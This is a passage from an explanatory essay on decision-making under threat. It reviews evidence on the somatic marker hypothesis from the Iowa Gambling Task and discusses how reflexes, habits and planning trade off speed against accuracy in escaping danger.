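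Maia and McClelland didn't show that this knowledge guided the players' choices, since the players might have worked out the answers only when asked. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland also didn't measure skin responses. They see the theory as being about emotional signals, whether or not the player is conscious of the facts. They think the patients support the theory because patients can know which decks are bad and still choose them.

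Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. One of the bad decks gives nine wins of $100 before a first loss of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues reply that giving up a choice also requires an emotional signal to stop.

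Later studies have given the theory little support. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin responses and knowledge. Players did well and began to show partial knowledge at around the 20th card, but their skin responses didn't distinguish good decks from bad at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task in which the chances of winning changed, and it did not confirm the theory either.

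The evidence for the theory is stronger when researchers combine many studies, but the effects are small. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.22 between healthy players' skin responses and their success, so skin responses account for about 5% of the variation in success. The difference in response between good and bad decks was smaller, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10. These figures may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

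Bodily reactions may therefore help a little, but conscious knowledge could account for most of the good choices in this task. The task also suits conscious reasoning, because players see exact amounts and can take as long as they like. They may do worse under pressure. *Performance Under Stress* found that stressed players failed to learn enough about the decks to guide their choices. A learned bodily reaction may not protect them either. Players can't learn from the game to fear the $1,250 loss until it has happened once, so a reaction learned this way gives no warning of a danger they have never met.

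### Dividing the work between reflex, habit and planning

Because each method fails in different circumstances, an agent does best with more than one. An animal's reflexes are fast enough to evade a diving hawk, but only if the hawk gives a signal that the animal's ancestors also had to respond to. Habits are quick too, and they suit dangers that an agent meets often and can survive. Planning is most useful for a new danger or a permanent loss, if the agent has a good model and enough time. In Mugan and MacIver's simulated chase, planning helped little in simple spaces.

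A habit can continue after an agent has stopped wanting what it brings. In tests like the one with the rat and the lever, animals with little training change their behavior when a food loses its appeal, but those with long training keep working for it, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Practice seems to move control from planning to habit, so an agent needs some way to return to planning when conditions change.

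Deliberation also has a cost while danger is approaching. Suppose a reflex gives an animal a 70% chance of escape. A carefully chosen route would give it 95% if it could start at once, but each second of thought lowers that figure by 10 percentage points. Planning is worthwhile only if it takes less than

$$\frac{95 - 70}{10} = 2.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

Biologists usually assume that prey should flee when the risk of staying equals what they would lose by leaving. Watching a predator also takes energy and attention away from things like feeding, and *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush* considers this as a further reason to leave soon after noticing one.

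An agent can avoid much of the delay of deliberation by planning in advance. *Space, Time, and Fear* suggests that planning in safety can prepare an animal to react well later, much as a fire drill does for people. In another test by Sporrer and colleagues, a sign warned players that the panther might be one that stopped attacking when they raised both hands. Even the first time they saw the sign, none of the 30 players ran for the shelter, whereas 86.7% did without it. Eight of them later raised their hands at a panther in a new place with no shelter, although nobody had told them it would work there. They had a response ready but no time to check whether it suited the new situation.
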